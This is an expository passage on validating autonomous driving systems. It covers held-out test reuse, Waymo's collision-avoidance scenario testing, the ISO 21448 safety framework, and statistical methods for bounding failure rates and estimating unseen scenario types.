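A held-out test becomes less reliable when a team uses it to choose between versions of a system, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a driving system, each with a true success rate of 55%, and tests them all on the same 100 changed routes. Chance alone will move each result up or down by about five percentage points. If the versions fail independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 64%. If the team publishes that version, the apparent nine-point improvement will disappear on new routes. Real versions of one system tend to fail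 on the same routes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Developers can also change a system in response to the failures they find. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this openly in *ROSE-Drive*. Their system combines a driving network called AutoMoT with hand-built driving skills, which AI coding agents revise after studying records of earlier drives. AutoMoT alone succeeded on 64.0% of Fail2Drive's 200 routes. The full system succeeded on 82.0% before any revision on Fail2Drive and 89.0% afterward. Of the full system's two results, only the 82.0% measures how it handles scenes its developers had not worked on.

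As a precaution, Huang and colleagues used only 68 of the routes for revision and held out the other 132. On the held-out routes, the final system succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% for AutoMoT alone. This is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 17 classes, so many of the held-out routes probably resemble ones used for revision. They also kept Longest6, a separate benchmark of 36 long routes, out of development. The revisions made on Fail2Drive raised AutoMoT's driving score on Longest6 from 44 to 52, so they did more than fix particular scenes. However, Longest6 mainly tests whether a car can keep driving well over long distances and is a weaker test of how it handles unfamiliar scenes.

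*AutoAgent0* similarly set aside 20 of the 100 pairs for calibration. On the changed routes in the other 80, its program raised the success rate of the SparseDriveV2 network from 52.5% to 85.0%, with one run per route. It also added trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so checking the planned path was not the only improvement.

Statisticians call the general problem adaptive data analysis, because each new question depends on the answers to earlier ones. Collecting fresh data for every question is safe, but 100 questions then need 100 times as much data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a method that needs data roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so 100 questions need about ten times as much. It also reports that no computationally efficient method can do much better for arbitrary questions.

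*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) applies similar ideas to test sets. Analysts can use the training data freely but can access the held-out data only through a program that checks their conclusions. If everything the program reveals can be described briefly, the held-out data can have influenced the analysts' choices in only a limited number of ways, so they cannot have fitted their conclusions closely to its quirks. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of wrong hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. It proposes an alternative that works for more kinds of hypothesis, in which researchers explore one data set freely and use the protected set to confirm their findings before publication.

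Developers download the Fail2Drive routes, run the tests themselves and can watch every crash, so they learn far more than whether a system passed or failed. They then submit their scores to a public leaderboard. A stricter version would keep some routes on a server, run the submitted systems there and return only an overall score.

Even that would not fully solve the problem. The statistical guarantees apply to data drawn at random from a fixed population, whereas Gerstenecker and colleagues designed their scenes by hand. A protected server could stop developers from fitting a system to the 200 routes, but they would still know that the test includes animals, blocked roads and missing cones. The only remedy is to keep inventing new classes of scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues provide tools for this, including an editor for placing objects on the road, and testers can use the rule-based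 expert to check that each new scene is solvable. Testers who want to use a new scene as a probe would need to keep it off the project's public scenario hub.

### From CARLA to real roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA, a simulator that is only partly realistic, is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The first claim is plausible for the systems they tested, which learned to drive in CARLA. But a network trained on real video might fail in CARLA because the graphics are unfamiliar, and still stop for a real truck across the road.

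The pairing reduces this problem because both routes have the same artificial graphics, so a network that can't handle them should do badly on both. The gap may still differ in size on real roads. CARLA reuses a small set of objects and layouts, which makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn. Real construction sites vary enough that a network relying on one arrangement of cones would often fail in training. Real data has its own coincidences, though, and a developer could look for them in the same way, by removing one cue at a time on a test track. A developer who wants to use simulated results for approval must also meet the simulation requirements in the 2026 UN regulation on automated driving systems.

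## Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its software through thousands of staged near-crashes before it lets its cars carry passengers without a driver in a new area. The fullest public account is *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), who all worked for Waymo. Unlike Fail2Drive's routes, the scenarios are private.

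Each test starts with someone else doing something unexpected, such as a driver running a red light, and the Waymo car has to brake or swerve. The programme excludes sensor failures and dangers the car itself creates, which Waymo tests in other ways. It would therefore not cover passing a stopped school bus, the fault behind Waymo's December 2025 recall.

### Where the scenarios come from

Waymo's engineers begin with a list of factors: the type of road user, where that road user starts and ends up, the signs and signals, the road layout and the manoeuvre. They combine the possible values of these factors and remove combinations that lie outside the operational design domain (ODD) or cannot lead to a conflict. They also consider conditions that could make a scene harder, such as a hidden object, a steep slope or low sun.

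The engineers then check the list against US crash databases to make sure it covers every known type of crash. Police reports contain little detail about the seconds before an impact, so they take realistic speeds and accelerations from video and sensor records of human drivers' crashes and near-crashes, and from Waymo's own cars.

The engineers use expert judgement to decide which differences matter. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, they vary the parked vehicles that block the view, but treat a road with two lanes in the car's direction as equivalent to one with five.

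Waymo first ran its driverless service around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. To prepare for San Francisco and central Phoenix, the engineers kept the common scenarios from Chandler and dropped those that needed a roundabout or a speed limit above 30 mph. Waymo's recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, so they added scenes in which someone breaks away from a crowd, suddenly leaves a crosswalk on a scooter, or jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

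### What happens in simulation and on the track

Waymo stages most scenarios on a closed track, with drivers and dummies playing the other road users, and records them with a car's sensors. Engineers replay the recordings in simulation with the new software in control, and can change the speed or position of the other road users to make the conflict more urgent. For scenarios that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with light rail trains, they generate the sensor data by computer. Waymo determines every pass or fail in simulation because it wants results within several weeks of choosing a new software version.

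Before each launch, Waymo checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car has to be level with the real one or ahead of it, so that any error overstates the risk. The track runs need soft targets that a car can hit safely, such as dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so they provide little evidence about conflicts with vehicles, which make up 52% of the scenarios.

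### The attentive driver Waymo uses as a benchmark

Waymo compares its software with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". No real person matches it, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, explains how NIEON works.

The model first needs a response time. Traffic often provides no clear moment at which to "start the clock", as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out. Waymo's staff therefore mark two moments by hand, following written rules: when the surprising behaviour begins and when the evidence of danger is complete. A formula fitted to human crashes and near-crashes then gives

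response time = a + b × (time between the two moments).

Once NIEON responds, its braking builds up over about 0.3 seconds to a deceleration of 8.3 m/s². Waymo simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, then uses whichever has the best outcome. This gives NIEON an advantage over a human, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

At 30 mph, NIEON would need about 13 metres to stop once it began braking, and every extra tenth of a second of response time would add 1.3 metres. The constant a therefore strongly affects how hard the test is. Waymo uses a quicker NIEON for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, but Kusano and colleagues publish neither value.

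NIEON takes over from Waymo's software only when the conflict begins, at the same speed and in the same place. If the software approaches a crowd too fast, NIEON starts at that speed too, and both may hit someone. The comparison therefore measures the emergency response but not any earlier caution that might have prevented the emergency.

*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of simulated scenario tests in general, arguing that they focus on avoiding collisions and do not assess driving as a whole. Waymo, however, reviews twelve criteria before a launch, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). Collision-avoidance testing is the fourth, and others cover traffic rules, predicted crash rates and behaviour around pedestrians.

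Waymo sorts the scenarios into safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. According to Kusano and colleagues, to pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in every group. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

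In their 2025 account, Favarò and colleagues write that minimum passing scores vary between groups. They do not publish the scores, so readers cannot tell whether every group still has to match NIEON.

### The published results

The evaluation for San Francisco and central Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, an average of about 370 per group. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. They give no scores for individual groups, so the margin is unknown.

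Waymo describes one group of tests, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car and the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The difference compared with NIEON was one collision. NIEON's behaviour had also changed, because it starts from the software's position and speed. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing. That judgement may well have been right, but the result depends heavily on the company's interpretation.

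Scanlon and colleagues published more detailed results for a much smaller set. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm was able to reconstruct 91 of them. They then simulated Waymo's software in place of one of the original drivers. Of the 36 avoidable crashes where that driver had been responding to someone else's mistake, the software prevented 20 through cautious driving alone, while the other 16 needed emergency action.

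| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in estimated serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. The injury estimates are more persuasive, because Waymo's software had a lower estimated injury risk than NIEON in all six crashes that one or both failed to avoid. But all six involved someone turning left across the car's path, so they cover a narrow range of conditions. The version that Scanlon and colleagues prepared in 2026 for SAE International, an engineering society, reports the same figures.

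### Are the combinations unseen?

Kusano and colleagues select combinations that could occur in the operational design domain (ODD), without comparing them with the software's training data. Some of the 13,000 scenarios probably contain combinations the software was not trained on, but nobody outside Waymo can identify them. The person jumping from a truck was new to the scenario database, but the software may have trained on something similar.

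The engineers also select scenarios by difficulty. They vary NIEON's response time and check that its failure rate in each group of scenarios changes by a statistically significant amount. If it doesn't, they add more scenarios. They see little value in adding many scenarios where NIEON avoids the collision easily or cannot avoid it at all, since those do not distinguish good reflexes from poor ones.

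This makes sense for measuring reflexes but is a poor way to find gaps in what a network has learned. Several systems in Fail2Drive failed when the road was fully blocked and when pedestrians were walking along the lane, scenes that an attentive person would find easy. Waymo relies on other methods to find such failures, including replaying large amounts of recorded driving with new software.

Waymo also tests object recognition separately. Kusano and colleagues estimate that including every appearance of every object would make the scenario set hundreds or thousands of times larger. They infer from the separate tests that the software will avoid a collision equally well whatever the object looks like. This assumes that appearance does not interact with the rest of the scene, and the driving experiments with town and night show that such assumptions can be risky.

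Waymo came closest to testing combinations systematically when it reran the whole San Francisco and Phoenix set in simulated light fog. This paired one condition with every conflict in the set, but Kusano and colleagues don't report separate results for the fog runs.

Scoring by group can also hide a failure on one combination. Suppose ten of the 370 scenarios in a group show a pedestrian stepping out of a crowd under a low sun, and the software hits the pedestrian in all ten while NIEON hits none. The software can still pass if it avoids ten crashes elsewhere in the group that NIEON does not avoid.

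The scenarios are also not clearly separate from development. Kusano and colleagues say that engineers can use the same evaluation to test individual software changes before choosing a version for release. They do not mention any scenarios that Waymo withholds from its developers, or say whether the recordings are also used for training. A fixed set of scenarios lets Waymo compare versions, but like Fail2Drive's public routes, it becomes less informative with repeated use, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing a held-out probe.

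### Does the database converge?

Kusano and colleagues claim that, as engineers keep adding scenarios, the database converges on a representative sample of the conflicts a car might reasonably encounter in its ODD. Their main evidence comes from road tests with a human driver on board. When the driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not. The researchers reviewed 419 of the resulting simulated collisions and found that the database did not cover 106 (25%). They then added scenarios to fill the gaps.

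Waymo concludes that the database already covered most conflicts, which is true, but a single batch of events cannot show convergence. Waymo would have to review successive batches of new events and show that the uncovered share keeps falling, perhaps from 25% to 10% and then to 3%. Of the 106 uncovered events, 46 had the same source, vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Even if the database had covered those 46, it would still have missed 60 of the 419 events, or 14%.

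The result also depends on how broadly Waymo defines "covered". If any scene of a vehicle leaving a parking space counts as a match for any other, the database will seem to converge quickly while missing important combinations.

"Representative" has a limited meaning here too. The database may contain an example of most kinds of conflict, but its scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and the engineers chose them partly for their difficulty. The failure rate on these scenarios therefore does not predict a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues do not claim that it does.

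Waymo now appears to track a more useful measure, the rate at which it discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. Favarò and colleagues include this rate in one of the criteria they list, but they publish no figures for it. If the rate fell steadily while the cars kept driving in varied conditions, that would support the convergence claim.

New combinations of conditions were still causing trouble for Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut hit San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but it told California's regulator that the "combination of circumstances" that day presented "a novel challenge" for its fleet, which had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point. The incident shows that a fleet can drive in a city for years without meeting every combination that matters there. It does not show a gap in the collision-avoidance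 database, because it was not a collision case.

### Scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a system that generates driving scenes with camera images and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words, moving other road users or steering the car differently.

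Many of Waymo's examples, such as a tornado and an elephant, are probably things the driving software never saw in training. A snow-covered street lined with palm trees is closer to an unseen combination of familiar things. The feature that changes the weather or the time of day may be the most useful for testing combinations. A tester could take a daytime scene with a pedestrian, change only the light, and compare the car's behaviour in the two versions.

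The result may not hold on a real road. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour in real ones. Waymo has no sensor data of its own to compare with the generated data for events its fleet has never recorded. Kusano and colleagues had warned that heavy use of synthetic scenes requires validated, realistic simulation of the sensors. Google DeepMind (2025) lists modelling the interactions of several independent agents as an unsolved problem for Genie 3, and traffic consists largely of such interactions. Waymo's adaptation may have reduced the problem, but the company does not say by how much.

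Waymo says the scenes create a more rigorous safety benchmark. But Google DeepMind wrote, in a post that Gizmodo reproduced, that the system generates environments "to train autonomous vehicles". The same scene cannot serve for both training and testing, and Waymo does not mention reserving any for testing in its announcement.

### Who checks the results

Waymo develops the software, writes the scenarios, sets the response time of the reference driver, runs the simulator and decides whether the result is good enough. Even if everyone involved is honest, the same oversight can affect every step. Engineers who did not think of a combination of conditions when they designed the software may not think of it when they write the tests.

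Outsiders have been involved in some of the evidence.

| Evidence | Waymo's part | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 collision-avoidance scenarios | Wrote, ran and judged them | None that Kusano and colleagues describe |
| Reconstructed fatal crashes | Ran the software and NIEON in simulation | An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing the client or the purpose |
| Safety case | Wrote and reviewed it | A certification company audited the programme |
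| Crash rates over 56 million miles | Operated the cars | Peer reviewers assessed the study |
| Generated scenes | Built and demonstrated them | None mentioned in the announcement |

Waymo's first reply is that it publishes its methods, in more detail than any other self-driving company had shared about its safety processes (Waymo, 2025). Most of the criticism above relies on these publications, but they leave out the scenarios, the response-time settings and the group scores, so nobody else can repeat the test.

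Favarò and colleagues also describe Waymo's internal checks. A committee of senior leaders reviews the results, and a safety board makes the final decision. A team that did not develop or run the tests writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has been enough to block a launch in the past, which suggests that the reviews influence launch decisions. But everyone involved in these checks works for Waymo, and the company withholds its numerical targets because, it says, industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure.

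The audit is a more independent check. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. According to the trade site EVMagz, the auditors examined how Waymo develops and maintains the safety case, including its policies and how it puts them into practice. Such an audit can confirm that Waymo follows a sound process, but it does not replace having an outsider run the scenarios.

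Crash rates are the best evidence that Waymo's cars are safe overall, because they depend on neither the simulator nor NIEON. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) reports on a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers. But an overall rate mostly reflects common conditions. If a dangerous combination occurred once every million miles and the car crashed in one case out of ten, 56 million miles would include only about six such crashes, which could easily go unnoticed in a good overall rate.

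An outside body could test Waymo's software on such combinations without making the company publish its database. It could write several hundred scenarios, keep them secret until Waymo had finalized the software for a release, and then watch Waymo run them. If the software failed at a much higher rate on these scenarios than on Waymo's own, and both sets were similarly difficult for NIEON, that would suggest that Waymo had fitted its software to its own tests or had overlooked important combinations.

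## ISO 21448 and the risk left by unknown scenarios

Waymo decides for itself which scenarios to test and how many are enough. ISO 21448, published by the international standards body ISO (2022), gives carmakers a shared framework for making and defending such decisions. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera can work perfectly and still produce an image in which a pedestrian disappears against a bright road. The standard defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in hardware and software.

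These weaknesses can lie in the specification or in the performance. Uber's design had a gap in its specification because it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If a network misses pedestrians at night because it was never trained on such cases, that would most naturally count as a performance weakness.

A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that activates such a weakness and so contributes to dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the weakness is the system's poor accuracy. ISO notes that several conditions can build up to trigger a failure, so the term covers combinations as well as single conditions.

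The current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), replaced a 2019 specification. ISO marked it for revision on 14 October 2025 and began a working-draft study for the second edition on 3 July 2026.

### Four kinds of scenario

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Its specification (ISO, 2019) sets a goal for three of the four resulting areas.

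| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: shrink by redesigning the system or restricting its use |
| Unknown | Area 4: no action | Area 3: find as many as reasonable effort allows, and move them to Area 2 |

A scenario is "known" if the developers know about it, whether or not the system has trained on it. A held-out probe therefore counts as known, because a tester built the scene. A scene can be unknown to the engineers even though the training data contains thousands of unlabelled clips of it. The division also does not separate unseen combinations from unseen values, since a new pairing of familiar conditions and a new type of vehicle can both start in Area 3.

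### Low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian

Suppose an urban taxi's developers have tested it in low sun, on wet roads and around pedestrians, but have never considered all three together. Sunlight reflects off the wet asphalt into the camera, the glare hides a pedestrian's legs, and the car needs more distance to stop. This scenario belongs in Area 3 because it is hazardous and the developers haven't thought of it.

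The developers might discover the scenario when a safety driver has to brake during a road test, or they might find it at a desk. The 2019 specification lists a rising sun as a problem for cameras and rain as a problem for radar, and adds that a potential scenario can result from "a theoretical combination of already observed scenarios". An engineer could find this one by combining the entries on such a list.

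The scene is now known, so it moves to Area 2. Under the 2019 specification, the developers can leave the design unchanged only if the probability of a dangerous event is below their target and there is no particular scenario in which the car systematically behaves unacceptably. A rare scene that the car mishandles every time can therefore still require a redesign.

The developers can improve the sensors or the software, or restrict what the system does. In one of the specification's examples, which is close to this case, reflected afternoon sunlight blinds a camera, and the system continues with reduced authority, using radar and other sensors. The taxi could slow down when it detects strong glare on a wet road. The developers then update the taxi's specification and repeat the hazard analysis, because slowing down suddenly could cause a rear-end collision.

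Next, the team retests the scene, along with functions that the change might have affected. If the taxi passes, the scene moves to Area 1. Under the 2019 specification, developers repeat tests of known triggering conditions for every release unless they can justify testing less. Repeating the tests helps catch old faults that return, but the scene is no longer a held-out test, so the team also needs a new one, such as a cyclist in front of headlights reflected by a wet road at night.

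Developers don't have to fix every known hazard. In another worked example from 2019, manhole covers and drink cans make a radar-based system brake unnecessarily. The developers fix every known case except a moving can, which they accept, perhaps reasonably, because they assume it is very rare.

### What developers must test

For known hazardous scenarios, developers evaluate the sensing, planning, braking and steering, and the complete vehicle, and then the residual risk. For unknown scenarios, they must show that the residual risk meets an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk they define as reasonable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the recommended methods include exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods.

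ISO 21448 appears to suggest testing combinations systematically, but not to require it. In the 2019 specification, only the objectives are binding, and notes to two tables mention combinatorial testing as a method that testers "can" use. The 2022 edition lists a NIST report on the method in its bibliography, and its annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance but set no requirements. The 2021 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, had already put its advice on choosing and sampling scenario parameters in such an annex.

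Betschinske and colleagues report one requirement that applies here, that the chosen methods must sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios. But developers can argue in many ways that their coverage is sufficient. A company could apparently comply without counting the pairs of conditions its tests contain, and two companies could both comply while testing very different combinations.

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), offers more help with building them. Its framework for scenario-based testing has three kinds of critical scenario, related to traffic, perception and vehicle control. The taxi's scene includes all three, because the pedestrian is part of the traffic, the low sun disturbs perception and the wet road affects control. A tester who takes one disturbance from each kind will therefore reach combinations that a sensor team or a braking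 team might miss on its own. However, ISO describes the three kinds in separate informative annexes, and the framework is for highways, where pedestrians are rare.

A companion standard, ISO 34505, covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. The criteria in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* include how often a scenario occurs and how critical and complex it is.

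ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including the data that developers use to train and test it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) reports simulations of layouts with hidden objects, clutter and narrow passages. The researchers logged each layout in which the navigation system broke its safety limits. They then linked the weaknesses, triggering conditions and results in a table that supports a safety argument based on ISO/PAS 8800.

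Such a table makes it easy to check whether the developers tested a combination, but it does not show that the test was independent of training. To show independence, the team would also need to record which scenes went into training and tuning, and keep close variants of the test scenes out of both.

### What 3,000 passes show

However the tester chooses the scenarios, a clean record leaves some risk, and the size of that risk depends on the number of runs. Suppose a car has a true failure rate p and completes n independent runs. It passes one run with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to rule out any failure rate so high that a clean record would be less than 5% likely. The limit is the value of p for which

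(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand. Claiming this with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 runs without a failure. The 95% figure means that a car that fails more often than once in a thousand runs would pass the 3,000-run test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular car is good enough, which also depends on what the tester knew about the car beforehand.

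An annex to ISO 21448 applies the same rule to distance driven. Betschinske and colleagues work through its example, an emergency braking system that must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If humans caused one such collision every 2 million kilometres, the system would have to drive about 6 million kilometres without braking unnecessarily.

The tester has to fix the length of the test in advance, because driving further after a failure until the average looks better would raise the chance of passing a bad system. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,750 runs to support the same claim as 3,000 runs without a failure. Starting again after a failure also raises the chance of passing a bad system if the changes between attempts do not help. A car with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test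 each time, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The runs must also be independent, with a constant failure rate. Running the same simulated scene 3,000 times may amount to a single test, since the software may do the same thing each time. A software update can change the failure rate, so developers must justify counting kilometres from the old version towards the new one.

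### Why rare combinations need weights

The bound applies only to the mix of scenarios the tester sampled from. If 3,000 random scenarios represent real driving well, they contain on average one example of a combination that occurs once in 3,000 scenarios. A car that always fails on that combination, and never elsewhere, would have a 37% chance of passing all 3,000. Good overall results therefore can't replace testing that combination directly.

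Probes have the opposite limitation. They can reveal that the car fails on a rare combination, but the share of probes it fails is not its failure rate on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, where each scenario counts according to how often it occurs in operation:

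overall failure probability = sum of (share of scenarios × failure probability within that share).

The following hypothetical figures show how much the weights matter.

| Scenario | Share of all scenarios | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, wet road, pedestrian | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0200% |
| Unlit night, pedestrian | 0.9% | 1% | 0.0090% |
| Everything else | 99.0% | 0.01% | 0.0099% |
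| Total | 100% | | 0.0389% |

The car fails in about one scenario in 2,600. A tester who ran each row equally often and ignored the weights would report a failure rate of 7%, about 180 times the true rate. The rarest row in the table accounts for just over half of all failures, so hand-picked tests that omit it can underestimate the rate.

ISO's annexes include a related calculation that makes probes much more useful. Betschinske and colleagues give it as

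rate of dangerous behaviour = rate of the triggering condition × probability of dangerous behaviour when it occurs.

Suppose road recordings show, with 97.5% confidence, that the taxi encounters low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian together at most once per 100,000 kilometres. The taxi then passes 369 independent probes of that combination, which shows, also with 97.5% confidence, that it fails there less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one failure per 10 million kilometres from this cause, with at least 95% confidence overall. Supporting the same claim through ordinary driving would take about 30 million kilometres without such a failure.

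This saving depends on the probes varying as the real scene does, in the height of the sun, the depth of the water and the pedestrian's movements. How often a car meets the combination may also depend on the car, since a taxi that chooses routes away from the sun will meet it less often than the human drivers whose recordings supplied the estimate. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no alternative they reviewed can fully replace road testing.

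The weights may be the hardest part to obtain in practice. Zhao and colleagues point out that the mixture of scenarios changes over time, for example when a city builds new roads. A tester can recalculate the result under several plausible sets of weights, and should be cautious if the conclusion depends on which set is right.

### When chosen scenarios find more faults

Zhao and colleagues also compare scenario-based testing with mileage-based testing. In scenario-based testing, the tester divides the operational design domain (ODD) into types of scenario and tests each one. Mileage-based testing samples scenarios as they occur on the road. They use a model from software engineering to show that neither method is always better.

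Suppose a car has one fault, which affects 1% of scenarios of one type. One tester runs 10,000 random scenarios. Another divides the ODD into 100 types and runs 100 scenarios of each. Which tester is more likely to find the fault depends on how common the faulty type is.

| Share of driving in the faulty type | Chance that random testing finds the fault | Chance that testing by type finds it |
|---|---|---|
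| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Testing by type is better than ordinary driving when the faulty type is rarer than average, because that type gets more runs than it would on the road. When the faulty type is common, most of the test runs go to types with no fault. If a fault is spread evenly over all types, testing by type is better only if the chosen scenes trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

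Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once every 5,000 years of operation, on average. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent more failures than fixing hundreds of those. This is a good reason to be cautious about judging a set of probes by the number of failures it produces. The argument is weaker when a rare failure would kill someone, because the calculation treats all failures as equally serious.

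The model assumes that developers repair a fault completely without creating new ones. This is optimistic for a neural network, because retraining it on one combination of conditions can change its response to others. Zhao and colleagues call the models proofs of concept and did not test them on a real car. Even so, testers need both random driving to find common faults and chosen scenarios to find rare ones.

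### Matching the simulator to the road

Testers run most large sets of chosen scenarios in simulation, so they also need to know whether the simulator produces the right failure rate. Zhao and colleagues propose a check called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimated failure probability is within a chosen tolerance of the road estimate, at a chosen confidence level.

In their invented example, the failures are near-misses, the tolerance is two percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

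| Stage | Near-misses on the road | Near-misses in simulation | Confidence that they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95% |

The second row makes extra simulation look more useful than it is, because the confidence rose mainly because the simulated near-miss rate happened to be higher. If that rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence only to about 84%, since 86% of the original statistical uncertainty came from the small road sample. More road tests would have reduced that uncertainty much faster.

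Even the improved simulator is far too inaccurate for a strict safety claim. A tolerance of two percentage points is 20 times a failure rate of one in a thousand. Tightening the tolerance would require far more road data, and the calculation does not work when the road sample contains few or no failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the results with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics.

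A simulator can also match the road's average near-miss rate while producing too many near-misses in rain and too few in low sun. A tester probing the combination of low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian would want to compare rates within that combination. The direction of the error matters too, because simulating a failure that never happens on the road wastes effort, whereas missing a real one can kill someone. The accepted conference version by Zhao and colleagues presents the measure as ensuring that claims based on simulation are statistically defensible. Another version describes the example as a first step, which fits the evidence better.

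### Estimating how many types remain unmet

All the weighted calculations so far need a list of scenario types, and the most worrying types may be missing from it. Statisticians can estimate what is missing with a method they developed for animal species and later applied to the words Shakespeare knew but never used, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites work that treats software testing as a form of species discovery.

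The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate. If T types have occurred exactly once in n observations, then

chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ T/n.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 conflicts in ordinary driving, and 150 types of conflict occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next conflict will be of a new type is 1.5%. This is because a conflict chosen at random from the records would have been new, had it come last, if its type occurred nowhere else in them, which is true of 150 of the 10,000.

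*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) includes a proof that the estimate is accurate for large samples, however many types exist. It also cites a sharper bound by Robbins, which implies a typical error of no more than about one percentage point for 10,000 observations. With an error of that size, the fleet's operator can tell when new types are still arriving but can't confirm that they have nearly stopped.

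The estimate also gives a cautious upper limit on the risk from new types of conflict. If the car failed in all of them, they would add failures in about 1.5% of conflicts. This is 15 times the target of one in a thousand, so the operator would need other evidence that the car handles most conflicts of new types.

Other estimates use the number of types that occurred twice, three times and so on. *Rarity of Singletons Matters &amp; Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes several. The Chao estimator puts the number of unmet types at roughly

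(types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice).

With 150 types seen once and 75 seen twice, that gives 150 unmet types, which is usually a lower limit. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new types will appear if the fleet collects t times as many further observations:

t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + t³ × (types seen three times) − …

The estimate works well when the amount of new data is no greater than the amount already collected, but can become unstable beyond that. If 40 types occurred three times, the running total for t = 1 (as much new data as existing data) goes from 150 to 75 to 115 as each term is added. For t = 3 (three times as much), it goes from 450 to −225 to 855. One year of fleet recordings can therefore support a reasonable forecast for the next year, but not for the next decade.

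These methods require independent observations from the mix of conditions the car will face. A week of fog in one city violates that requirement because it produces many similar conflicts at once. Waymo could not apply the formula to its database of 13,000 scenarios, because a hand-picked database does not meet the requirement at all. The 419 simulated collisions from its road tests would be more suitable, although they reflect where and when the company chose to drive.

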